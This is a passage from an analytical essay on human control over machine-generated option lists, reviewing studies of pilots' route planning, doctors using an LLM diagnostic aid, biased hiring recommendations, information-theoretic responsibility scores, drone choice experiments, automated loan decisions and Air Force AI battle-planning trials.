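Accuracy still has some bearing on control. The woman with 1,000 photographs wants to name the objects correctly, and with the list she succeeds 74 more times. She and the program together respond better to what is in the pictures, the relevant reason here, so the forced choice may improve tracking in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. It is hard to argue that she had more control when she was guessing among sixteen labels and getting more photographs wrong. But for the 30 photographs she would have got right alone, she knows the answer and the program stops her from giving it.

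This defence of forced choice works only if there is a right answer that the person would accept. The care home's manager has to weigh seven minutes against separating twelve residents from their carers, and no set of past cases records the correct answer to that. A designer could calibrate a program on the plans earlier managers chose and promise that its lists would contain such a plan 95 per cent of the time. But the promise would be about what other managers preferred, so a manager who disagreed with them could be confined to a list that had excellent coverage but left out the plan she wanted.

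## Does being free to reject or add options undo the influence of the list?

The care home's manager could get round that list if the program let her enter her own plan, because she already knows which plan she wants. But people often turn to a decision aid because they have no plan in mind. Being allowed to go outside the list helps them only if they can think of something better and compare it fairly with the machine's options. Experiments with pilots, doctors and people choosing job candidates suggest that a machine's options can interfere with both.

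### Thirty pilots and a line of storms

When a thunderstorm blocks an airliner's route, someone has to work out a new one. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this job to 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They assigned the pilots at random to three versions of a planning program, ten to each:

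- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route by clicking on points on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **Constraints:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the pilot had both of these tools, and the computer also suggested a route, without being asked, as soon as it detected a problem.

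Every pilot had a free choice of route. The instructions for the automatic version mentioned the original route and the computer's alternative, then added, "You may accept either of these plans or develop your own."

On the first of four simulated flights, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. Eighteen of the 20 whose program could suggest a route took exactly the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed further away. Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable and attributed the difference to how the pilots had worked. A pilot drawing a route by hand reached a junction where he had to decide whether to turn south or carry on. He zoomed in, saw how near the storm was, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of the others looked at a finished route on a national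 map and thought it looked fine. The researchers had predicted that suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they hadn't noticed that the prediction applied to this flight, and they admitted that they had "unintentionally mimicked" the pilots who accepted the suggestion.

On the second flight the suggestion helped. The southern route looked easier on the weather map, but because of headwinds it took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Four of the ten sketchers went south, and three of the ten never opened the wind display. Of the other 20 pilots, 19 went north.

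The third flight tested what happens when the computer's plan is poor. Storms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the program did not account for uncertainty in the forecast. It suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have merged. It could find a better western route only if the pilot changed the default limits to allow light turbulence and light rain. Three pilots with the constraints version and four with the automatic version took the eastern route. One sketcher worked out the same route himself and took it.

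In their NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this result as one design causing "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, which means four pilots instead of one. Even if the design made no difference and five of the 20 pilots were always going to fly east, dividing them at random into two groups of ten would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often a bad suggestion misleads people. The record of what the pilots examined and said as they worked is more useful.

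People who receive a suggestion might stop looking for alternatives. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out detailed plans in more than one direction.

| Flight | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 (poor suggestion) | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The guess fits the first flight but not the third, where nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored alternatives and four still took the poor route. Several of them looked much harder for faults in their own plan than in the computer's. They had produced a western route but rejected it solely because they found a moderate amount of turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. Seeing no other alternative, they returned to the computer's route without considering what would happen if the forecast for the storms beside it was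 wrong.

One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. A log of his work would make him look fully in control, because he considered the suggestion, drew an alternative, compared the two and made a decision. (The sketcher who flew east also said afterwards that the western route was better, so people can make this mistake without a machine's help.)

The fourth flight had no clearly best route. Going north saved three minutes and about 2 per cent of the fuel, while south kept the aircraft further from a storm that was moving north-east. Among the sketchers, five went north, four went south and one kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues concluded that designers should let people create their own plans even when the computer offers some, because pilots differ in what they prefer and nobody can say objectively who is right. This is a good argument for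 open choice, and it holds even if people don't outperform the machine.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both the pilots and the dispatchers to conclude that a suggestion early in a person's own work affects how they understand the situation as well as how they judge the possible solutions, and that a poor suggestion can push them strongly towards a poor decision. The dispatchers' results make it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots, but both groups used the same program, so the results don't show that the effect would occur with a different kind of aid.

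These pilots also saw one new route rather than a list. Layton and colleagues thought it might help to show the best route on each side of a storm, because the pilot would have to study the weather to choose between them. But they warned that people might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one, or fail to notice that the computer had suggested a poor option. Their experiment didn't test either idea.

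### Adding one's own options

Endsley and Kaber found that performance in a simulated control task was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. This is a problem for people who dislike forced choice, because they often recommend letting the person contribute options. Taken at face value, the result favours the rigid system over decision support, where the person may help to generate options.

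One likely reason is that devising options as well as reading the computer's takes time, and in a task that keeps changing, the situation may have changed before the person can choose. She may also drop a sound idea of her own because the computer shows a different one. We can't tell from poor performance alone which of these happened. But Endsley and Kaber found that when the computer selected the option, people had a lighter workload and understood the situation better, although performance improved only slightly. Selecting an option evidently takes effort, and probably more when there are more options.

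The result should matter most when people must decide quickly. If the lander's commander has ten seconds, a button that lets her enter a fourth site may be useless or distract her from choosing well among the three on the display. A town planner with a month to compare land-use plans has time to add one.

The advice to "let people add their own" could also mean that the care home's manager writes down a plan before she sees the list, adds one after reading it, or gives the program limits and lets it generate plans within them. The constraints version of the flight planner worked the last way. On the first flight, nine of the ten pilots who used it took the computer's route, and most of them looked no more closely at the junction near the storm than the pilots who received a suggestion automatically. Helping to produce a plan evidently doesn't ensure that people examine it.

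What a person tells the machine can also affect what it offers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) concerns this effect in medicine. Suppose a doctor asks a language model for possible diagnoses and mentions that she suspects pneumonia. If the model puts pneumonia first because she mentioned it, she may mistake the ranking for independent confirmation of her suspicion.

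A program can instead help people work out their own options. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared two kinds of help for pilots who had to divert to another airport. One recommended airports, which tended to make pilots reason backwards from the program's answer. The other, which the paper calls continuous support, helped them assess the situation from the start. Pilots with continuous support thought more about matters the program didn't cover. Similarly, on the first storm flight, the sketchers discovered the uncertain forecast because they had to build the route themselves.

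### Doctors who could keep their own answer

Doctors often reject a machine's wrong suggestions. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often. They gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a program that used a language model to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and displayed the sources it cited. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own. CORA gave one answer instead of a list, so the study tests the freedom to reject a machine's option but not the effect of showing several.

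The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Out of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. But the study's figures imply that CORA's answers were right in 644 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The doctors got 31 answers right that CORA had wrong, and 67 wrong that CORA had right. As with the distorted photographs, people lost more correct answers than they gained by departing from the machine's answers.

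To judge control, we should look at the decisions in which CORA was wrong. In 48 of these, the doctor had been right at first, and in 17 of the 48 the doctor gave up the right answer. Having doctors answer first is a common safeguard, but it didn't fully protect them here.

In another 44 decisions, both the doctor and CORA were wrong. These are the closest the study comes to a list that leaves out the correct diagnosis. All 110 corrections came from decisions in which CORA was right, so none of the doctors in these 44 switched to the correct diagnosis, though they were free to. CORA may not be the cause, since the doctors had already got these questions wrong once, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered without CORA.

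The sources seem to have mattered a great deal:

| | Doctor thought at least one source supported CORA's answer | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

The doctors almost always resisted a wrong answer when no source seemed to support it, but usually accepted it when one did. This is a practical example of the worry about Michael's civil servant, whose software chose the arguments as well as the options. A doctor who reads the sources is checking the machine against evidence that the machine picked out.

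The second row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. The doctors also judged which sources were supportive, so a doctor already inclined to switch may have been more likely to call them supportive. Wrong answers that come with plausible sources may also be harder to spot even without the sources. An experiment that showed the same wrong answer to some doctors with sources and to others without would distinguish between these explanations.

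CORA used Llama 4 Scout, an openly available model that newer ones have surpassed. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors wouldn't necessarily be better at catching those that remained, and might be worse at it if the mistakes came with more convincing sources.

### Choosing whom to interview

A choice between job candidates may have no correct answer. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. Some received simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of one race. People who worked without recommendations, or with recommendations that favoured no group, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured a group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90 per cent of the time.

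The participants were online volunteers, and a recruiter who will have to work with the successful candidate might take more care. But the result shows a weakness in the right to reject. If two candidates are equally qualified, choosing either is defensible, so someone who follows a biased recommendation makes no visible mistake. The bias shows up only across many decisions, so a person looking at one shortlist has no particular reason to use their right to overrule it.

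This complicates the argument that people should make the final choice when the reasons don't settle it. Those may also be the cases where a small push from the machine sways people most easily, because they have no strong reason to choose otherwise.

The order of a shortlist can matter too. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, simulated hiring on a website for freelance workers. Moving candidates from an under-represented group up the list generally led people to select them more often, but how much it helped depended on the job and on the candidates' profiles. The list therefore influenced people's choices, but their own preferences still counted.

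### Telling the influences apart

People often describe all these effects as *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough against other evidence. Layton and colleagues objected that labels like "overreliance" are too shallow to help a designer. For example, in their own experiment, pilots on both the first and third flights accepted the computer's route, but telling them to "look for alternatives" would have helped only on the first.

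The first flight provides the best evidence of *narrowed search*. None of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion worked out a detailed plan on both sides of the storm, while four of the ten sketchers did. The difference is statistically significant, though the narrower search caused no harm on that flight.

On the third flight, pilots searched widely and then judged the options unevenly. A pilot who rejects his own western route and returns to the computer's eastern one is treating the computer's plan as what he will do if nothing else passes. This is a little like *anchoring*, in which a first figure pulls people's later estimates towards it, but the pilot isn't adjusting an estimate, and the experiment supports the narrower description better.

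Chanda and colleagues looked for automation bias in their results. They argued that doctors who deferred blindly would have accepted nearly all of CORA's wrong answers, whereas these doctors kept about two-thirds of the right answers that CORA contradicted. The doctors were discriminating, but they relied on whether a source appeared to support an answer, which sometimes misled them. Telling them to check more carefully might not help if they checked the same sources.

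None of these experiments isolates order effects, but web search offers cleaner evidence. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had students look things up on Google and secretly swapped the first two results for some of them. The students still tended to click the first result, even when it was the less relevant one. Clicking a link is a much smaller commitment than choosing a treatment or a target, so the effect may be weaker in serious decisions. The study supports Sharkey's suspicion of ranked target lists, but it doesn't show how large the danger is.

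*Time pressure* is the least certain of the explanations. It may be why joint generation went badly for Endsley and Kaber, and it seems likely to make every other effect worse, since a hurried person searches less and relies more on whatever is at the top of the list. But none of these experiments gave people the same list with different amounts of time, which would be needed to show this.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one effect may not fix the others. Shuffling a list addresses the effect of order, but a pilot who sees two routes in random order may still never look for a third. A better sketching tool makes it easier for him to find a third route, but not to judge it by the same standard as the computer's routes.

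### When a suggestion widens the search

The computer's suggestions could also help pilots. On the second flight, it showed them a route that four of the ten sketchers had passed over. On the third, the pilots with an automatic suggestion examined more directions than anyone else, perhaps because seeing one complete route prompted them to ask about the other side of the storm. Pilots without suggestions also wasted a lot of fuel. On the third flight, one sketcher flew all the way round the eastern side of the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required.

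The same thing can happen in ordinary work. The magazine Aerospace America describes a trial at Alaska Airlines, starting in mid-2020, of a program called Flyways, which alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they plan a route. For example, it might suggest a small change that would catch a better wind and save seven minutes. Over six months the dispatchers accepted 32 per cent of its suggestions, so they clearly felt able to say no. We can't tell from the figure whether they rejected the right ones, but a dispatcher who understands a suggestion and rejects it has at least considered another route.

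In a more direct test with lists, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 clinicians 302 difficult cases from published reports. The clinicians wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses, then revised them with access to search engines and standard references. For half of the revisions, they also had a language model that proposed diagnoses. The right diagnosis was among the top ten on 51.7 per cent of the lists revised with the model, compared with 44.4 per cent of those revised without it. The model also led clinicians to write more comprehensive lists.

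A list can help here because recognising a diagnosis is easier than thinking of it. A doctor who hasn't considered a rare infection may see that it explains the patient's fever and rash. Because she is still gathering possibilities, she can add the infection without giving up any she already had. The pilots and dermatologists had to settle on one answer, so accepting the machine's meant dropping their own.

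But the model's top ten contained the right diagnosis in 59.1 per cent of the cases, more than the clinicians' final lists did. So in some cases the clinicians seem to have seen the right diagnosis and left it out. A doctor who is free to depart from the model's list can keep a good idea it missed, but she can also reject one it offered, and she can't tell at the time whether she is making that mistake.

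## How much of the outcome does the chooser determine, and does the feeling of control match it?

A clinician who accepts a model's diagnosis and one who rejects it may both feel that they made the decision. Researchers can easily ask about that feeling, but it may be a poor guide to how much the person influenced the outcome. To check whether the feeling matches the influence, researchers also need a way to measure the influence.

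### The chooser's share in bits

Information theory measures a choice by how far it narrows down the possibilities. One *bit* is the information given by the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the care home's eight evacuation plans are all equally likely to go ahead, choosing one takes three such questions, or 3 bits (log₂ 8), because each answer halves the number of plans left, from eight to four to two to one.

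If the program lists three of the eight plans, the manager supplies at most log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits by choosing one. The program has already supplied the other 1.42 bits by discarding five plans. The manager supplies less if her choice is predictable, and nothing if she always takes the first plan on the list.

The number of bits a chooser supplies doesn't indicate which parts of the outcome she controls. The three fastest plans all cross the same bridge, so choosing among them doesn't affect the route. If the list instead had the fastest plan on each road, she would still supply at most 1.58 bits, but her choice would determine the route.

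Bits also measure how much information a choice supplies, not how much the choice matters. Choosing between a plan that separates twelve residents from their carers and one that separates nobody supplies at most one bit, as does choosing which of two identical minibuses leaves first. A weapons operator who refuses one attack in a thousand might save a busload of children with that refusal, but supplies only about a hundredth of a bit per decision.

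The manager's share also depends on the starting point. Her program can represent more than 10²⁴ combinations, and selecting one of them takes about 80 bits, so her 1.58 bits would be only 2 per cent of the total. But almost all of those combinations are hopeless, so she loses nothing when they are excluded.

### A score between 0 and 1

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure what they call causal responsibility. They mean a person's actual contribution to outcomes, which is separate from the person's duties or legal liability. Their formula is

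Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the action that finally happens, and *Y* is everything the machine measured, concluded and selected. *H*(*Z*) is the *entropy* of *Z*, the average number of bits needed to identify the action. To calculate it, we multiply the probability *p* of each possible action by log₂ *p*, add the results and change the sign. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average number of bits that someone who knows *Y* still needs. The model assumes that only the person can account for this remaining uncertainty, so the ratio is the person's unique share.

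Suppose a factory inspector accepts or rejects items with the help of a light that turns red for half of them. If she follows the light 90 per cent of the time, whichever colour it shows, she rejects half the items, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who can see the light but not her decision still lacks 0.47 bits of information about that decision, so her score is 0.47. If she follows the light 99 per cent of the time, her score falls to 0.08. The score isn't the percentage of cases she decided, since she scores almost a half when she goes against the light in only one case out of ten.

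A score of 0 means the machine's output completely determines the action. A score of 1 means the action is statistically independent of the machine's output, so knowing the output wouldn't help anyone predict the action.

To calculate a score, a designer needs to know how often each combination of machine output and human action occurs. Douer and Meyer derive these frequencies for a weapon whose software classifies objects as targets or as harmless. They calculate them from how common targets are, how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from harmless objects, and the values each uses for the different correct and incorrect decisions. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and has information that the machine lacks.

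When the operator and the machine have the same values, the operator's score is below 0.2 if the machine is more than twice as good at telling objects apart, and close to 0 if it is more than three times as good. If the two are equally good, her score is about 0.4 to 0.6 when both are very capable and 0.6 to 0.8 when both are poor. A large difference in values can raise her score, because a rational operator relies less on a machine set to allow mistakes she considers terrible.

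In this model the operator always makes the final decision. She can abort any attack the software proposes and attack objects it classified as harmless, but her score can still be close to 0. The score is the same whether she has to approve each attack or only has the chance to stop it, as long as time pressure doesn't affect her decisions. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a person in the loop can be misleading, because meaningful control requires at least some causal responsibility.

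### What the score can miss

The formula has a serious weakness for judging lists, because it measures only what varies. Suppose the care home's program varies its lists so that all eight plans are equally likely in the long run. A manager who chooses evenly among three plans each time scores 1.58/3, or 0.53. But if the program shows the same three bridge plans every time, its output can't explain any variation in the outcome. The manager then scores 1, although she can't send the vehicles by another road. The score doesn't fall when a program permanently omits an option, which is perhaps the most complete form of agenda power.

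A high score isn't evidence of good judgement either. An inspector who decided by tossing a coin would score 1. One who always did the opposite of what the light indicated would score 0, because the light would still determine her decision.

A person can also have a low score because she rarely needs to use the control she has. Suppose an inspector checks every item carefully and agrees with an excellent machine 9,999 times out of 10,000. Her score is close to 0, but she might be the only reason a dangerous item never leaves the factory. Douer and Meyer's score measures her average contribution, and they leave responsibility for a single past event to future work.

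They discuss an earlier measure for single events, which gives a person a share of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would have made the person's action decisive. The manager with three bridge plans can't change the route by choosing differently, but she could have if the program had listed a plan on another road. That is one change, so her share in the route is 1/2, which reflects how close she came to deciding it. Her choice still supplied zero bits about the route, which is the measure of how much of it she decided.

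### Do people know how much they contribute?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the score the researchers' model predicts with how people behaved and how much they felt they had contributed. In the experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but their lengths overlapped with those of good items. A red or green light showed how an automatic system had classified the item. The students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

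Half of the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and half saw ones that were hard to tell apart. Everyone worked with two systems, a good one that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and a poor one that classified 69 per cent correctly. They made 100 decisions with each, the first 50 for practice. A second experiment gave 30 other students the hard rectangles and two systems that were equally good at telling items apart. One system balanced its mistakes much as the students' payoffs did. The designers had set the other system's threshold very low to avoid missing defects, so it showed red for about 80 per cent of items and was wrong about half of those.

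| Rectangles | System | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good, suitable threshold | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Good, very low threshold | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

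The measured scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the predictions across the six averages, but some were far from the predicted values. With the hard rectangles and a good system, students had more than three times the predicted influence because they relied too much on their own judgment. In the first experiment, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light, so their extra influence made their decisions worse.

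How much the students felt they contributed also correlated strongly with their measured contribution (0.94). This is the best evidence here that people can tell how much they are contributing. However, the correlation comes from group averages, which can agree even when many individuals misjudge themselves. The students also learned after every decision whether they had been right, while a doctor or a loan officer may wait months to find out. And they reported how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it, which isn't quite the same as reporting whether they felt in control.

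The students seem to have judged their contribution mainly by how good they thought the system was, and less by how much they had actually contributed. Douer and Meyer inferred this from statistical links between the students' answers, so it is less certain than the effect of the systems themselves. If this is right, people could underestimate their influence when a system merely looks impressive and overestimate it when a system looks clumsy.

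### A drone with one, two, four or six possible actions

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, tested how the number of options affects people's sense of autonomy. They showed 274 people ten short videos of a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery or an obstacle. The screen then displayed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the person had up to seven seconds to choose one. Depending on the person's group, one, two, four or all six actions were available, and the program greyed out the rest as not recommended.

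In each of the first nine scenarios, exactly one action saved the drone, and everyone could select it. No action worked in the tenth, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one crash. They left that scenario out of the accuracy results. They asked people about their autonomy and how meaningful the task was after the first, fifth, ninth and tenth scenarios.

People with two actions felt clearly more autonomous than people with one, and those with four or six felt about the same as those with two, even though the most information a choice can carry keeps rising. It is 0 bits with one action, 1 with two, 2 with four and about 2.6 with six.

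After the first round, people with a choice of actions rated their autonomy only 0.2 to 0.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with one action, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fifth round, the gap was about 0.7 to 1 point. People with one action also found the task less meaningful overall than those with two or six. The number of actions had no clear effect on motivation, but the task involved only about ten minutes of interaction, far less than a job would.

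The group with one action made the fastest and most accurate decisions. The main comparison found no significant differences in accuracy among the other three groups, even though someone guessing at random would be right half the time with two actions and only a sixth of the time with six. When shortening the lists, the researchers had kept the wrong actions that people in an earlier study chose most often, so the most tempting mistakes remained. A more detailed analysis found that people with six actions were at first about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two, but this gap had almost disappeared by the ninth round.

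The single option's success is little evidence about forced choice in general, because that option was always right in the nine scored rounds. People could fail only by not selecting it. If it had been right in only six of those rounds, nobody in that group could have saved more than six drones, however well they understood the situation. The tenth round doesn't show the effect of withholding a better action, because the actions the program withheld would have failed too. To find out how restricting people's choices affects the outcome when the machine is wrong, researchers would need rounds in which the program greys out the action that would work, and a comparison group that could still select it. Faas and colleagues accept that the benefit depends heavily on accurate recommendations.

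Among people with at least two actions to choose from, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the scale. Faas and colleagues take this as evidence that autonomy helps performance. But performing well could equally have made people feel more autonomous, since they learned after each round whether they had saved the drone, and those who kept saving it had good reason to feel capable.

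The second action gave people real influence in the first nine rounds, because one action saved the drone and the other crashed it. But it only added a way to fail. In the tenth round, no choice could prevent a crash. Afterwards, people with four or six actions still rated their autonomy about 0.9 points higher than people with one. They were probably thinking of all ten rounds, and they may not have realised that every action would have failed. Even so, their sense of autonomy didn't depend on whether their latest choice could have saved the drone.

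### Loan officers with no say

In the extreme case, the machine decides and the worker only passes on the result. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied a large bank that uses a system they call CleverLoan for loans of up to 100,000 dollars. An earlier version made recommendations that loan consultants could change or ignore. Since 2017 the system has approved or rejected each loan and set its terms. Consultants enter the customer's details and announce the decision, which they can't overrule even if they have known the customer for years.

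The researchers interviewed 39 consultants, as well as managers and staff at the system's supplier. Consultants who had made their own loan decisions before CleverLoan generally felt that it had demoted them, and one described feeling "more like a data entry assistant". Those who had come from positions such as the service desk felt that the system had promoted them to real consultants, and one found it reassuring that "you can't actually make mistakes". Both groups did the same work and had no official influence over loan decisions, but they felt differently about the job because they compared it with their previous jobs.

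According to Faas and colleagues, the loan officers began to manipulate the data they entered to influence the system's decisions and regain some autonomy. If an officer can turn a rejection into an approval by changing a figure, she has causal influence over the outcome but no formal say in it. Douer and Meyer's formula would still give her a score of 0, because it attributes any influence that passes through the machine to the machine. For the same reason, it would not count the influence a traveller has by telling a booking program when she wants to arrive.

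An officer who alters a figure regains influence over the decision, but not proper control. The bank had introduced CleverLoan partly because it blamed high default rates on its consultants' inconsistent judgements. The officer might be correcting an unfair rejection or doing a favour for a friend. Either way, the bank's records would attribute the decision to the machine, so nobody could question her reasons. A right to challenge the decision openly would let her influence it without entering false data.

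### When a small choice reassures

How much control people feel is therefore weak evidence of how much they have. The feeling matched their actual influence well when students made many similar decisions and immediately learned the results. But at the bank, people with identical official powers felt very differently about them. In the drone task, most of the feeling came from having any choice at all, and the amount of choice barely affected it.

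People can also miss an option only if they know about it. The drone program displayed the actions it had ruled out, which probably made the restriction more noticeable. If it had hidden them, people who were left with two actions might have felt even freer while having the same influence. The experiment didn't test this, but it matters because most lists don't show what they leave out. The care home's manager may feel quite free when choosing among three bridge plans if she has never heard of the hill road.

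Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit such feelings by offering "pseudo-choices" that have little practical effect. Designers could also offer them without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose a designer tests two versions of the evacuation program, one showing a single bridge plan and the other showing two, by asking managers how much control they feel they have. If managers respond as the drone participants did, the version with two plans will score higher, and the designer will have no reason to offer another road.

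Asking people how they feel is still useful, especially when they feel powerless. The bank's experienced consultants had made loan decisions themselves, so they knew what they had lost, and they were right to complain that they no longer decided anything. The newcomers really were satisfied, but their satisfaction did not show that they had any say over who got a loan.

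## What happens when military staffs choose among machine-made plans and targets?

The bank's loan consultants knew that they no longer made the decision, but military commanders who use machine-made lists hear officials insist that commanders still decide everything and that the software only gives them more options. Knowing how commanders got their options before the software existed helps in judging that claim.

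### How a staff prepares options

The commander explains the aim of an operation and sets limits. Staff officers then normally draft several plans (courses of action), play each one through against the enemy's likely responses (war-gaming), and compare the results. The commander's choice is open because, under US Army doctrine, he or she can approve a plan, change it, or reject them all and have the staff start again.

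Suppose a brigade has to take a town across a river by dawn. Its staff would put every plan to five tests:

- **Suitable:** the plan achieves the aim within the commander's guidance. Shelling the town from the near bank fails, because the brigade has to hold the town.
- **Feasible:** the brigade has the time, troops and equipment. Flying everyone across fails if there are only four helicopters.
- **Acceptable:** the result is worth the cost and the risk. Rushing the bridge might work but lose half a battalion.
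- **Distinguishable:** the plan differs in some important way from the others. Crossing the bridge at three o'clock and crossing it at half past three are the same plan.
- **Complete:** the plan covers who does what, when, where and how, including what the troops do once they are across.

A plan that passes all five is eligible, but according to Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, it must also meet the commander's criteria, which may include a limit on casualties, the level of risk and political considerations.

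The fourth test protects the commander from near-duplicates, but not from a staff that puts its favourite plan beside two hopeless ones, which officers call "throwaway" courses of action. Software seems more likely to produce near-duplicates than throwaways, like the care home's three bridge plans.

### Three hundred answers to one problem

In 2025 the US Air Force's battle laboratory at Nellis, near Las Vegas, ran three experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The second covered only the choice of the best weapon system to destroy a target that someone had already identified. Six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to write software for this task. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions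 to about 20 problems in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. Six aircraft, five weapons and ten departure times make 300 combinations, so a list that long may contain very few distinguishable plans. Henley doesn't report how many it contained. Nobody could have read every solution, because twenty problems in an hour leave three minutes for each, or 0.6 seconds per solution. In practice a person would look at the top few, so the ranking matters much more than the total. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told DefenseScoop that the programs could rank their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. The top five could still be nearly identical, such as one aircraft leaving at five different times.

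Major General Robert Claude, who also worked on the project, gave reporters more modest numbers. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. He added that not all of the machine's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

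Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. This is compatible with the general's warning, because at equal error rates a program that offers thirty times as many options offers thirty times as many bad ones. The bad options may also share a cause. For one company, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, so one flaw accounted for over two-thirds of the invalid ones. A commander who distrusts the first option and takes the second gains little if both have the same flaw.

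### Under a minute, and 97 per cent viable

In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators faced broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software generated plans in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard.

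The comparison favours the machines in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Ohlund also said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the company behind the 97 per cent had prepared all the data beforehand, adjusting every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance for its program. The human operators had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified substitutes for the systems they knew. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

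Some of the advantage is probably real, though. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best programs retained all of it. War also involves stress and unfamiliar problems, although its data rarely come in tidy spreadsheets.

The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers manually added effects such as closed airfields. The score of 97 per cent therefore doesn't show that the programs had learned not to use infrared weapons in cloud.

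Software could already save planners hours of work more than twenty years ago. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which combines the Red Cross's own observations with a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, cites a 2003 study in which a planning tool cut a process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Slow drafting is therefore probably not the main reason commanders have continued to rely on human staffs.

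### What "viable" leaves out

Henley doesn't define "viable". In a War on the Rocks article on military headquarters, the word means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, which is roughly the test of feasibility. A plan could pass that test and still result in too many deaths or be indistinguishable from another plan on the list.

Another article in War on the Rocks, on oversight of AI targeting, describes a harder case. Intelligence has found an enemy commander in a compound, and a strike would be lawful. But he is in talks with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire, the compound is near an important cultural site, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A viability rating covers only whether the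 strike would work.

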